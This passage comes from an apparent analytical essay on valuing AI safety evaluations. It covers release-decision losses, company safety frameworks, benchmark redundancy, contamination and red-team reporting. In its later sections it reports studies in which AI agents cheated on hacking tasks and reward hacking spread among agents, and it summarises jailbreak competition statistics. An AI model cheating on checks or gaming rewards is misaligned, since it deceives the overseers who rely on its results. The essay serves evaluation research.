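When the loss is 100, only test A is worth buying. At 300, missing an unsafe model matters more relative to a needless delay, so test C becomes the best choice. At 1,000, the default changes to delay, so a test is useful only if a clean result would justify release. A clean result from test A leaves the probability that the model is unsafe at 0.105%, just above the threshold for release, while a clean result from test C lowers it to 0.025%.

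The losses also determine how large a test needs to be. Kaur derives the standard of evidence for release from the ratio of the loss from an unsafe deployment to the loss from a needless delay. Suppose that ratio is 100 to 1, and the assessor thinks a model is equally likely to give harmful answers at an unacceptable rate or at half that rate, which would be acceptable. If the unacceptable rate is 1%, the assessor needs about 900 prompts without a single harmful answer by Kaur's formula. At 0.1%, they need about 9,200, and at 0.001%, about 920,000.

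### Who sets the losses?

A developer loses revenue from a delay, but other people would suffer most of the harm from an unsafe release. Suppose the developer expects to bear only $20 million of the $100 million loss. Its best choice is then to release at any probability below 5%, so test A, which never raises the probability above 1.96%, is worth nothing to the developer. A regulator who counts the whole loss would value the same test at $49,000 and might reasonably require it.

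Fines could narrow this gap, but probably not by much at current levels. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million each time a large developer violates its own safety framework (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*). A $1 million fine would raise the developer's loss in this example from 20 to 21, and test A would still be worthless to the developer.

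Counting everyone's losses doesn't always favour more testing. If a delay also deprived the public of $1 million in benefits, the total cost of delay would be $2 million, the ratio of losses would fall to 50, and Test A would again be worth nothing. The test itself can also do harm. *A Conceptual Framework for Ethical Evaluation of Machine Learning Systems* (Gupta, Hullman and Subramonyam, 2024) subtracts an evaluation's cost and the ethical harm it causes from the information it provides. Its example of harm is the crashes involving Tesla's self-driving systems during tests on public roads. It weights different kinds of harm by the team's priorities or a regulator's requirements, but does not tie the information to a particular decision.

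Some researchers want the public to help decide how much risk is acceptable. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) mentions proposals for panels of different stakeholders. Such a panel could set the ratio of losses, or the highest acceptable probability of a defined harm, and leave the assessor to calculate which tests are worthwhile.

### What company frameworks imply about losses

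Companies rarely publish that ratio. Stelling and colleagues, most of them at SaferAI, examined the safety frameworks of twelve AI companies. None stated its risk tolerance as a combination of probability and severity, and none documented how it had set that tolerance.

Some companies did define severe harm in numbers. xAI's framework set its threshold for misuse at more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. If delay costs $10 million and the potential loss is $1 billion, release is the best action when the probability of that loss is below 1%. With a potential loss of $200 billion, the probability must be below 0.005%, or one in 20,000. The two companies may not differ so much in practice, because neither figure estimates what an unsafe release would cost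 on average. But without a probability, outsiders can't work out which tests would change either company's decisions.

Most frameworks instead use capability thresholds. If an AI model can perform a certain task, the company must add safeguards or improve its security. Such a threshold implies a minimum loss only when combined with a risk model. Suppose a company adds a $5 million safeguard when its model reaches a certain level of hacking skill, and a risk model puts the probability of a serious attack at that level at 0.5%. If the safeguard would prevent the attack entirely, the company is acting as if the attack would cost at least $1 billion. If the risk model put the probability at 0.05%, the same policy would imply a cost of at least $10 billion.

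Clauses about marginal risk, the harm a model adds compared with some baseline, complicate this further. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* reports that developers choose different baselines. Stelling and colleagues found that both OpenAI and Anthropic allowed themselves to consider competitors' practices. Under its framework, Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if another developer reached dangerous capabilities without equivalent protection.

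Such a clause can make a test worthless without any change in the test. If a competitor's model would cause 80% of the harm anyway, the loss from an unsafe release falls from 100 to 20, and test A no longer affects the decision. If every developer reasons this way, each can conclude that the test isn't worth buying, even though the public would benefit if they all used it. Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk relative to competitors could lead developers to collectively weaken their standards.

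### Other decision models for AI evaluation

Several recent methods set the amount of testing without accounting for the consequences of a wrong release decision. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) lets testers stop and the developer release the system once an upper bound on the probability of a new kind of failure falls below a threshold. The method controls the risk of stopping too early but takes the threshold as given. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) ends testing on a task when the estimate is precise enough and shifts effort to areas with more uncertainty. This saves money, but the assessor could spend the savings on reducing uncertainty that doesn't affect the release decision.

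*Reliability of AI Agents* (Zhang and Esposito, 2026) does include a decision: it models a company that tests an AI agent repeatedly and can pay engineers to repair it. Zhang and Esposito prove that a finding is worth nothing exactly when the best repair would be the same whatever the finding was. This is true if the company cannot make any repairs, and also if it can fix every fault for free, because it would then fix them all without testing. If the agent has two possible faults and the company can afford only one repair, the company gains by learning which fault is worse. The testing budget therefore cannot be judged separately from the repair budget.

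The same applies to release decisions, where the assessor may be able to add safeguards instead of delaying. Suppose a safeguard costs $0.3 million and prevents 90% of the harm. It is not worth using at the initial probability of 0.2%, but after an alarm from test B, it reduces the expected loss from release from $0.50 million to $0.35 million, including the cost of the safeguard. Test B was worthless when delay was the only alternative, but adding the safeguard option makes it worth about $30,000. An assessor who leaves out realistic actions will undervalue tests that raise weak but useful alarms.

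Srivastava's framework, published in November 2026, applies value-of-information analysis to company pilots (small trials of AI systems). In one invented example, a company is considering an agent that would issue customer refunds by itself, but company rules permit only a shadow run, in which the agent's decisions have no effect. The shadow run can reveal errors but not savings, so it has zero information value for deciding whether the agent is worth deploying. Srivastava still recommends spending $15,000 on it, because the error rate could help the company decide whether to allow a live pilot. However, the framework does not calculate what that risk information is worth.

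In another example, a company is considering a $140,000 pilot to help decide whether to expand an agent that needs human approval. The agent's risk rating at the larger scale is above the company's limit whatever the pilot finds, so the company can't approve the expansion as proposed. The pilot's apparent value of about $335,000 depends on the company being free to approve it, and Srivastava recommends redesigning the proposal before paying for a pilot. AI assessors could make the same mistake if they valued a test as though it could stop a release when the company had already committed to a launch date.

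Srivastava also sets a limit on expected loss, separate from the calculation of benefits. In one scenario the limit is $300,000 a year. A pilot handling 300 cases a day has an expected loss of $219,000 without any controls, so it passes. At the proposed 1,644 cases a day, the loss would be $1.2 million, and the planned reviews would reduce it only to about $828,000. Under such a limit, large benefits cannot offset an unacceptable risk. The limit also changes which tests are worth buying, because a result that could move the expected loss across it matters even when the benefits are much larger than the loss.

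### Value beyond the release decision

Other people may use a test result after the developer has decided to release. Suppose a bank is deciding whether to connect the AI model to its payment system. Connecting an unsafe model would cost the bank $25 million, and waiting would cost it $100,000, so the bank should wait if the probability that the model is unsafe is above 0.4%. An alarm from test B raises the probability to 0.5%. If the developer publishes the result, test B is worth about $5,000 to the bank. Ten such banks would together gain as much as the developer gains from test A.

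Publication also makes developers more accountable. Stelling and colleagues argue that publicly scoring safety frameworks puts reputational pressure on companies and helps regulators, investors and civil society organisations. Published test results could do the same for individual models, although the benefit is hard to express in dollars.

Deterrence is easier to put into the model. Srivastava considers a person who gains *G* from undetected abuse, pays a penalty *F* if detected, and would gain *T* by behaving honestly. Abuse is worthwhile only if the probability of detection is below

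$$p^* = \frac{G-T}{G+F}$$

With a gain of 2 from undetected cheating, a penalty of 3 for being caught and a payoff of 0.3 for honesty, honesty is the better choice when the chance of detection is above 0.34. If a developer faced the same payoffs when deciding whether to skip safety work, a test that caught half of unsafe models would deter it, provided that the developer knew about the test and expected to be penalized if caught.

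Neither the retrospective nor the prospective value of test A includes this benefit, because both calculations fix the initial probability at 0.2%. If dropping the test let that probability rise to 0.8%, the expected loss from release would be $800,000, compared with $151,000 when the assessor uses the test. The test would then be worth about $649,000 instead of $49,000, with most of that value coming from keeping the initial probability low.

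Tests also contribute to research. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, model tests as an early warning that AI systems are approaching a dangerous level. A set of tests gives a lower bound on how dangerous a model is, and this bound lags behind the true level. If the tests have a constant sensitivity *r*, the chance that they miss a threshold the model has passed by a distance *d* is $e^{-rd}$. For a model one unit past the threshold, doubling the sensitivity from 1 to 2 lowers the chance of a miss from 37% to 14%. Better tests would improve detection in this way for every later model, whatever happened to the current release. Bova and colleagues also mention that evaluators run tests to learn why systems become dangerous and how to reduce the danger, but their model does not include these benefits.

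Competition between developers may stop decision-makers from acting on a good estimate. One response is what Open Philanthropy calls an "if-then commitment", in which a developer promises to take a specific action, such as pausing training, if a model crosses a capability threshold. If the developer keeps its promise, the assessor can calculate the value of a result that might otherwise have changed nothing.

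## Benchmarks: many scores, little independent information

Developers now report dozens of benchmark scores with each frontier model. Alibaba reported 40 rows of language benchmarks for Qwen3.5, and Moonshot AI reported 43 for Kimi K2.5. Some of these benchmarks cost thousands of dollars to run once. The better the other scores already predict a score, the less information it adds, so an assessor who counted every score as separate evidence would quickly become overconfident.

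### Two factors behind 133 benchmarks

The fullest study of this question comes from Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*. They collected public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks as of May 2026. Most models have scores on only a minority of the benchmarks, so 2,604 of the table's 11,172 cells, or 23.3%, contain a number. Their tool, BenchPress, predicts the rest in four steps:

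1. Convert each percentage score *s* to log(*s* / (100 − *s*)), which spreads out scores near 0 and 100.
2. Rescale every benchmark to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.
3. Fit a simple formula to the known scores.
4. Use the formula to fill the empty cells, then convert the results back to ordinary scores.

For model *m* and benchmark *b*, the formula is

$$\hat{x}_{mb} = \bar{x} + (\bar{x}_{m} - \bar{x}) + (\bar{x}_{b} - \bar{x}) + u_{m1}v_{b1} + u_{m2}v_{b2}$$

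The first three terms are the overall average and adjustments for the model's and the benchmark's averages. The last two describe how a model departs from that pattern on a particular benchmark. BenchPress finds the *u* values by holding the *v* values fixed, then does the reverse, and repeats until both converge.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos use two factors for two reasons. When they hid known scores and predicted them with a related method, the error was lowest with two factors and rose with more. Two factors also explained over 90% of the variation in every block of the table with no missing scores. The hidden-score test is better evidence because the complete blocks are tiny. The one with 13 benchmarks covers only six models, so five factors would explain all the variation around the models' average, whatever the scores were.

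The first factor is general capability, and scores on all 133 benchmarks rise with it. The second separates coding and long-document tests from web-search and competition-mathematics tests.

BenchPress predicted hidden scores with a median error of 4.6 points, compared with about 10 for guessing each benchmark's average. Zeng and Papailiopoulos then looked for a small set of benchmarks that would predict the rest of a model's scores. The best five were GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam, Codeforces, MMLU-Pro and ARC-AGI-1, which gave a median error of 3.93 points. A cheaper set, made up of GPQA Diamond, MMLU-Pro, Aider Polyglot, MATH-500 and AIME 2026, gave a median error of 4.55 points.

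Both figures make the predictions look somewhat better than they are. Zeng and Papailiopoulos chose the sets using the same table on which they measured the error, and they warn against reading the results as a test on new data. They also counted the five known scores as predictions with zero error, which could affect up to 420 of the 2,604 cells.

### Predicting newly released models

A harder test used 27 models released between DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.1. For each one, BenchPress had only the scores of earlier models and a few randomly chosen scores of the new model. The median error was 9.20 points with one known score, 4.83 with five and 2.57 with ten.

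Part of the improvement from five to ten known scores is arithmetic, because their errors again count as zero. Grok 3 Beta had only 21 scores in the table. With ten errors set to zero, its median error of 0.5 points is roughly the smallest of the other eleven. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had 79 scores and a median error of 5.7 points, which is probably closer to what a buyer should expect.

Some predictions also miss by much more than the median error. An interval that contains the true score 90% of the time is about 27 points wide. Suppose a developer must add safeguards if its model scores above 50% on a hacking benchmark. A prediction of 40% would leave a range from about 27% to 54%, so the developer should run the benchmark. If the prediction were 20%, the developer might be able to skip it.

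The table mixes scores from developers and third parties, who used different prompts, scaffolds, amounts of reasoning and benchmark versions. Zeng and Papailiopoulos note that changing the software that runs a test can move a score by more than five points, which is as large as their typical prediction error. BenchPress therefore predicts the score that would be publicly reported, not the score a controlled test would produce. The paper is also unclear about how many scores came from the model's own developer, giving the share as about half in one place and about four-fifths in another.

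The share matters because developers choose which scores to publish, and BenchPress can be tested only on published scores. If developers leave out benchmarks on which a model did unusually badly, BenchPress's errors could be larger on unpublished scores than on published ones. Testing it by hiding published scores and predicting them would not reveal this.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos do not conclude that predictable benchmarks are unnecessary. Running one can still show where a model fails, whether it may have seen the test questions before and how it handles new kinds of data. It also produces transcripts to read, which a predicted score does not provide.

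The median correlation between a benchmark and its closest match is 0.97, although some of these correlations rest on only five models. The lowest, 0.62, is between a safety suite and the coding test HumanEval, so the correlation is weakest where a safety assessor would most want it to be strong. A good set of capability scores may therefore be of little use for predicting how safely a model behaves.

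### Structural and predictive tests disagree

Two factors leave some variation unexplained, and researchers disagree about how to tell whether that variation matters. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) applied two standard tests to 96 model configurations with scores on the same 12 benchmarks. Four of the benchmarks were "economic", meaning they imitate paid professional work or multi-step tasks that require tools.

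In the structural test, the economic benchmarks did not form a separate factor. Only one factor was stronger than random data would produce, and release date alone accounted for about half of its variation.

In the predictive test, Zhu held out each economic benchmark and predicted it from the other eleven. A simple average of those eleven scores explained 77% of the variation, and a three-factor summary explained 81%. The extra factors therefore contained some information, although the simple average predicted better when Zhu switched from linear methods to decision trees.

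Zhu attributes the disagreement to different standards of proof. With 96 configurations, a second factor has to be fairly strong to stand out from noise, while a small improvement in prediction is easier to detect. Anyone who claims that a benchmark measures something new should therefore say which test it passed.

Neither result settles which data sources a safety assessor should choose. Four percentage points of variation would matter far more if they included differences in the ability to carry out a serious attack than if they reflected formatting habits. The predictive test also removed only one of the four economic benchmarks at a time, so it could not show what they contributed together. Retrospective value-of-information analysis has the same problem when it removes sources one by one.

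### How a shared error hides two useful benchmarks

Suppose an assessor has two hacking benchmarks and a prior variance of 4 for θ, the log rate of serious harm. Each benchmark's reading has an error variance of 1.0. Of this, 0.9 is shared, perhaps because both use simplified networks without defenders, and 0.1 is the benchmark's own noise.

With one benchmark, the posterior variance is 0.80. With both, the average reading has an error variance of 0.9 + 0.1/2 = 0.95, and the posterior variance is

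$$\frac{1}{1/4 + 1/0.95} = 0.77$$

Removing either benchmark alone raises the variance by only 0.03, but removing both raises it by 3.23. Each looks almost worthless when assessed separately, although together they eliminate four-fifths of the initial uncertainty.

The retrospective values are just as misleading. If the benchmark readings are 2.0 and 2.1, the estimate is 1.66. Dropping either one moves the estimate by less than 0.06, so each benchmark has a retrospective value below 0.004. Dropping both returns the estimate to 0, so the pair has a retrospective value of 2.74.

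A shared error can make the accurate source look wrong. Suppose θ is 0, but a fault in the simplified networks raises both benchmark readings to 4.0. A red-team exercise, with an independent error variance of 2, gives the correct reading, 0. The estimate from all three sources is 2.34, which is closer to the benchmark readings than to the red-team reading.

| Removed | Estimate without it | Retrospective value | Surprise ratio |
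|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark 1 | 2.29 | 0.003 | 0.15 |
| Benchmark 2 | 2.29 | 0.003 | 0.15 |
| Red team | 3.23 | 0.80 | 3.8 |
| Both benchmarks | 0 | 5.46 | 7.0 |

An assessor who removed one source at a time would investigate the red team, the only source that was right. Each benchmark looks unsurprising because it agrees with the other. Removing both together gives a ratio of 7.0, which would occur by chance less than 1% of the time.

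Real benchmarks can share errors for many reasons, such as using the same scaffold, the same AI judge or tasks from the same public collection. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) examined 71 quantitative results used as evidence of AI progress and found that 52 came from a single programme run by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Costa calls these results valuable but says they are not 52 independent replications, because their errors can be correlated through shared tasks and methods.

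### Grouping the sources

The simplest remedy is to remove related benchmarks as a group. In the example, this gives the correct value of 3.23 for the pair, which is what a buyer would lose by dropping both. To decide how many to keep, the buyer also needs the value of adding a second benchmark to the first, which is 0.03. Together, the two values suggest buying only one benchmark, presumably the cheaper one.

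The assessor has to decide what belongs in each group, and trying every combination is impractical. Twelve benchmarks form 66 pairs, and 133 form 8,778. The assessor can use correlated scores, or a shared scaffold or grader, to identify candidate groups.

Navasardyan and Davtyan (2026), in *A Statistical Audit of Physical-AI Benchmark Redundancy*, found two such pairs among 12 benchmarks of spatial and robotic reasoning. Both benchmarks in one pair test whether a model can point to a place in an image. The researchers then built a smaller set by repeatedly adding the benchmark that best separated the models and was least predictable from those already chosen. One of the pointing tests was chosen first. The other separated models better than all the remaining benchmarks but was chosen fifth, because the first test already accounted for most of its variation. Four benchmarks kept 78.5% of the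 full set's usefulness for ranking models, a measure that does not involve harm.

### Shapley values

Shapley values offer a way to divide credit without choosing groups. They come from the theory of cooperative games, where they share a joint reward among the players. Here the players are the sources, and *v*(*S*) is the reduction in variance from a set of sources *S*. With *n* sources, the Shapley value of source *i* is

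$$\varphi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\text{all orders}} \big[v(B \text{ with } i) - v(B)\big]$$

where the sum covers all *n*! orders in which the sources could arrive, and *B* is the set of sources that arrive before source *i*. This is what source *i* adds on average if the sources arrive in random order. In the example, a benchmark adds 3.20 when it comes first and 0.03 when it comes second, so each has a Shapley value of 1.62. The two values sum to the pair's full 3.23. As *Quantifying Feature Contributions to Overall Disparity Using Information Theory* (2022) explains, Shapley values always add up to the total.

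Shapley values are useful for sharing credit or costs between the teams that built the benchmarks, and they correct the impression that neither benchmark contributed anything. But no choice a buyer faces involves a benchmark that reduces the variance by 1.62. If each benchmark costs $100,000 and the assessor would pay $100,000 to reduce the variance by 1, the first benchmark bought is worth $320,000 and the second about $3,000, so the assessor should buy only one. Using Shapley values, the assessor would value each at $162,000 and buy both.

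Choosing sources by Shapley value can also lead to a worse set of purchases. Adding the red-team exercise to the two benchmarks gives Shapley values of 1.20 for each benchmark and 1.04 for the exercise. A buyer who could afford two sources and chose those with the highest values would buy both benchmarks, leaving a variance of 0.77. Buying one benchmark and the red-team exercise would leave 0.57.

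*Unsupervised Features Ranking via Coalitional Game Theory for Categorical Data* (2022) addresses this problem for variables in a data set. One of its methods picks the variable with the highest Shapley value, excludes any that overlap too much with those already picked, and repeats. The user has to choose the threshold for overlap.

The opposite situation can produce the same Shapley values. In *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025), one example has a decision-maker who wants to know whether two random bits, each 0 or 1, differ. One bit alone is no help, while both together give the answer, so each gets half the total value. Two copies of a single informative bit also get half each, as in an example from *Information Decomposition based on Cooperative Game Theory* (2019). A buyer needs both of the complementary bits but only one of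 the copies, and can't tell from the Shapley values which case applies.

Shapley values also take more computing. For the eight kinds of source in the Ukrainian study, they would need 256 fits of the model, one for each possible set of sources, whereas removing one kind at a time needed nine.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Grouping and Shapley values both assume that the assessor's model includes the shared error. If it doesn't, the model treats the second benchmark as independent confirmation of the first. In the example, the posterior variance would be 0.44 instead of the correct 0.77. The estimate's actual expected squared error would be 0.80, the same as with a single benchmark. The assessor's 95% credible interval would contain θ only 86% of the time.

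More benchmarks make this worse. With ten benchmarks that share the same error, the mistaken model would give a variance of 0.10, while the actual squared error would be 0.87. The model's 95% ranges would contain θ only about half the time.

*Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) shows that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones. Here, ten benchmarks provide about as much information as 1.1 independent ones. No number of benchmarks could reduce the posterior variance below 0.73, because averaging does not remove the error they share.

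Leaving the shared error out of the model also distorts the budget, because the second benchmark then appears to have a prospective value of 0.36, eleven times its real value of 0.03.

An assessor may notice the problem because the benchmarks agree too well. With the shared error, the squared gap between the two readings averages 0.2, compared with 2.0 if their errors were independent. One model is too few to tell the difference, but independent errors would produce an average as low as 0.2 across ten earlier models less than once in 5,000 times.

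However, such close agreement shows only that the benchmarks measure nearly the same thing, not how much of it is harm and how much is shared error. The same is true of the high correlations in the BenchPress table. To separate harm from shared error, the assessor needs a different kind of source, such as incident records from earlier models.

Leaderboards also double-count a skill when they average in two tests of it. Navasardyan and Davtyan studied 12 benchmarks, two of which test pointing, so an ordinary average gives pointing twice the weight of reasoning about video. When they merged each of the two pairs of closely related benchmarks into one score, 22 of the 51 models moved at least three places in the ranking.

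### Saturation

The information in a benchmark can shrink even if nobody changes its questions. In the earlier observation model, 40 tasks gave a reading of θ with a sampling variance of approximately

$$\frac{1}{n\beta^2 p(1-p)}$$

where *n* is the number of tasks, β is 0.5 and *p* is the model's success rate. The variance is 0.4 at a success rate of 50%, but about 10 at 1% or 99%. The assessor pays for the same tasks and gets a reading 25 times less precise.

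When ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test made of interactive environments, launched in March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation reported in *ARC-AGI-3* that frontier models scored under 1%, although humans could solve every environment. Eight months later, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on a setup adapted for the company's models, according to ARC Prize, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

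In March, the test could hardly distinguish one frontier model from another. It could still have been worth running, because a high score would have been important news. Tests of dangerous capabilities can help to rule out a danger when a model scores near zero, but a score of 100% on any test gives only a lower limit on the model's ability.

The adapted setup also complicates comparison with other models. Mowshowitz reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79%. An assessor who compared Astra's 100% on the adapted setup with Fable's 79% on the standard one would rank Astra higher, even though Fable did better on the standard setup, where scores were still low enough to distinguish the models.

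Zhu cites a study of sixty benchmarks that found nearly half were saturated, with higher rates among older ones. Saturation can make a benchmark look redundant. Zeng and Papailiopoulos found that scores are easier to predict when models differ little, so BenchPress may predict a saturated benchmark well only because every model scores about 95%.

Replacing a saturated benchmark restores the information but breaks the link with earlier results. Kapoor and colleagues list five popular benchmarks, including SWE-bench and ARC-AGI, that have had successors within the past two years. Even a revision can change the scale. METR measures the length of task that a model can complete half the time. Costa estimates, from seven models tested on both versions of METR's benchmark, that a doubling of this length on the old version corresponds to an increase by a factor of about 2.3 on the new one. An assessor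 who joined the two series would mistake some of this difference for progress. Costa calculates that detecting a 10% change in the slope between versions would take about 31 models tested on both.

### Contamination

A benchmark is contaminated if its questions or close copies were in a model's training data. Suppose a model can solve 40% of new tasks but has memorised the answers to half of a benchmark. Its score is then 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 70%.

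If the assessor knows that the model memorised half the tasks, but not which ones, they can still work out that its true success rate is 40%. But the estimate is much less precise, because a given change in ability moves the score only half as far. Forty tasks, half of them memorised, give as much information about the model's ability as roughly 11 clean ones.

Usually the assessor doesn't know the share either. If it could be anything from zero to a half, a score of 70% is consistent with an ability anywhere from 40% to 70%. Adding more tasks with the same problem does not narrow this range, so contamination acts as a source bias. It is also a shared error if the same training data included several benchmarks. Contamination can increase from one model to the next, so a correction based on earlier models may be too small.

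Comparing models may not reveal contamination. Zhu describes a price index built from benchmark scores. Removing the benchmarks suspected of contamination hardly changed the ranking of the models (correlation 0.998), but it changed the index by 0.49 log points a year, a factor of about 1.6. That change matters to an assessor who wants to estimate a rate of harm, though a buyer who only wants the best model could ignore it.

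### Unpredictable scores may be noise

Even if predictable benchmarks add little, unpredictable ones may not be worth choosing, because their scores may just be noisy. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) applies a method based on BenchPress to 54 measures of agent performance, predicts them with a median error of 6.3 points, and describes the hardest ones to predict as having "unique signal". Navasardyan and Davtyan are more cautious and acknowledge that noise may be what makes a benchmark hard to predict.

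Small benchmarks are noisy. If a model has a 50% chance of solving each of 50 independent tasks, its score has a standard deviation of 7 points. Someone who predicted the score knowing the model's exact ability would still have a median error of nearly 5 points, about the same as BenchPress's. The BenchPress table includes several mathematics contests with 30 problems each and one benchmark with 12. Rerunning a benchmark on the same model shows how much the score varies from run to run, but not how much it depends on which tasks the designers chose.

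Even a repeatable, unusual result may have nothing to do with harm. In a normal model, the prospective value of benchmark *i* under squared error is

$$P_i = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(\theta, y_i \mid Y_{-i})^2}{\operatorname{Var}(y_i \mid Y_{-i})}$$

The denominator is the variation in the benchmark's scores that the other sources cannot predict, which is roughly what BenchPress measures. The numerator depends on how closely that variation relates to harm, which a table of scores cannot show.

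Suppose the scores on three benchmarks each have an unpredictable part with variance 1. In the first, that part is noise. In the second, it is skill at mental rotation, which is unrelated to cyberattacks. In the third, it is skill at moving through a network undetected, and its covariance with θ is 0.6. The prospective values are 0, 0 and 0.36, although all three benchmarks are equally hard to predict.

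A high prediction error is therefore not by itself a reason to run a benchmark. A very low error is a better reason to skip one, because a score that can be predicted almost exactly from the other scores can add almost no information about harm. This rule can fail when the new model doesn't resemble the old ones. Zeng and Papailiopoulos say that BenchPress cannot reliably predict scores for a model without a close match in the table. For example, if a developer trained a model heavily on writing exploits, an assessor might predict from its general scores that it would get 30% on a hacking benchmark when it would actually get 70%. The assessor would discover the error only by running the benchmark.

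## Red-team reports: searches without a fixed sample

A red team's report may be the most alarming evidence in an assessment, but it is hard to estimate θ from it. A benchmark has a fixed list of tasks, so an assessor knows how many chances the model had to fail. Red-team testers, whether people or programs, work without such a list. They look for failures wherever they expect to find them, change their approach as they learn, and often write up only what worked.

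Public competitions are better documented than most private exercises. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, covers 19 competitions since September 2024, with over $1 million paid in prizes. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reported $300,000 in prize money for the contest's latest version. Next to the newest challenge, the tracker lists 4,508 red-teamers, 5.7 million messages, 26 models and 157,308 successful breaks. The ranking for that challenge has only 24 models, so these totals may include other tests.

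### Failures out of how many attempts?

The breaks in Gray Swan's totals amount to 2.8% of messages, and 1,179 people, or 26% of participants, achieved at least one. Readers could not calculate either percentage from a report that gave only the number of breaks.

Three failures imply a failure rate of 1% if the red team made 300 attempts and 0.01% if it made 30,000. Suppose the other evidence puts the rate at 0.1%, with a variance of 0.667 on the log scale. A report of three failures has a sampling variance of about 0.33, and the team's source bias adds 1 to that variance. The report roughly doubles the estimate if the team made 300 attempts and roughly halves it if the team made 30,000, but its retrospective value is 0.59 in both cases.

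An assessor who knows only that the number of attempts was between 300 and 30,000 has little reason to raise or lower the estimate, so the retrospective value is close to zero. The prospective value also falls, from about 0.22 to 0.12, because the missing count adds about 1.8 to the error variance.

Even with complete counts, the choice of denominator matters. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) tested 22 models on 23 hacking tasks and audited every transcript for cheating. Under the ordinary prompt, models passed 41.5% of tasks on average, but only 26.1% without cheating. Cheating therefore made up 37.1% of passes, or about 15% of all attempts. Earlier audits had found it in 0.3% of logs and 3.4% of successful runs. Counting per pass instead of per attempt raises the rate in Kouremetis's data by a factor of only 2.4, so most of the gap between these results and the earlier ones must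 come from differences in the models, the tasks and how hard the auditors looked.

Some evaluators measure effort in money instead. FAR.AI, a non-profit research group, tested four models under identical conditions for *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). Testers broke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each, but found no reliable break for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. The amount they spent on each of those two models is a lower limit on the cost of a reliable break. A statistical model can use this limit if the report gives the amount.

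### Attempts that learn from one another

Red teams often stop when they find something. This looks like a source of bias, but it does no harm to a Bayesian analysis if the team logs every attempt. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the probability that the first success comes on attempt *n* is

$$p(1-p)^{n-1}$$

If the team had instead planned exactly *n* attempts and succeeded once, the probability would be *n* times as large. Since the factor *n* does not depend on *p*, Bayes' rule gives the same posterior in both cases.

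A simple average of teams' success rates can overstate *p*, the chance that an attempt succeeds. If *p* is 1% and many teams each stop at their first success, the average is about 4.7%.

A tester may use logged results to choose the next prompt. Kher, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, point out that some standard confidence intervals don't allow for this because they assume a sample size fixed in advance. But their Bayesian model assumes that each prompt has a constant success rate, which isn't true for a red team that is learning.

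Suppose testers fail 90 times, discover a new method and then succeed in 9 of their last 10 attempts. Their overall success rate is 9%, which describes neither phase. A model that assumed a constant 9% rate would predict about one success in the next ten attempts, when nine would be a better guess. The assessor needs the order of the attempts and a record of which ones used the new method.

Attempts by the same person also tend to resemble one another. If ten testers each make 100 attempts, and any two results from the same tester have a correlation of 0.05, the 1,000 attempts contain about as much information as 170 independent ones. An assessor who treated them as independent would overstate the prospective value of the exercise and would too often find the results of later exercises surprising.

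The models being tested can learn from one another too. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents that could cheat to pass an automated check. When the shared record of teammates' work was empty, 33% of agents cheated in the first round. After seeing a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% did. Runs that share a record are therefore far from independent, and a red team that tests agents one at a time would miss much of the cheating.

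### Worst cases and average use

A red team looks for the worst thing a model can do. Incident records come from ordinary use, and many benchmarks report an average over their tasks. Suppose two AI models each receive the same 10,000 different queries. Model A gives a harmful answer to one query half the time and never to the others. Model B has a one in 10,000 chance of giving a harmful answer to each query. A's worst query is 5,000 times as likely to get a harmful answer as any of B's, but B produces twice as many harmful answers on average. A red team that found A's bad query would report a 50% success rate, and might find nothing on B.

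Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, distinguish three quantities. Worst-query risk is the highest probability of a harmful answer among *n* queries. Behaviour frequency is the share of queries for which that probability exceeds a threshold. Aggregate risk is the chance of at least one harmful answer when the model answers each query once. In the example, aggregate risk is 50% for model A and 63% for model B.

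None of these is yet a rate of harm. To connect a successful attack to θ, the assessor needs something like

$$\text{successful misuses per year} = A \times q \times s$$

where *A* is the number of malicious attempts per year, *q* is the share that use a method as good as the red team's, and *s* is that method's success rate. The exercise measures only *s*. With 100,000 malicious attempts and a success rate of 50%, there would be 500 successes a year if *q* is 1%, and five if it is 0.01%. The assessor would have to estimate *q* from other evidence, and it could rise quickly if someone published the method.

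Worst-case estimates are also sensitive to the prior. Kher and colleagues show how to calculate a posterior for the lowest refusal rate among a set of harmful prompts. Suppose a model refuses each of 100 prompts ten times out of ten. With independent uniform priors, the posterior median for the lowest rate is only 64%. A prior that uses the results on each prompt to inform the estimates for the others would give a much higher figure. Red teams of different sizes are hard to compare for a related reason, since adding prompts can lower the minimum refusal rate but can't raise it.

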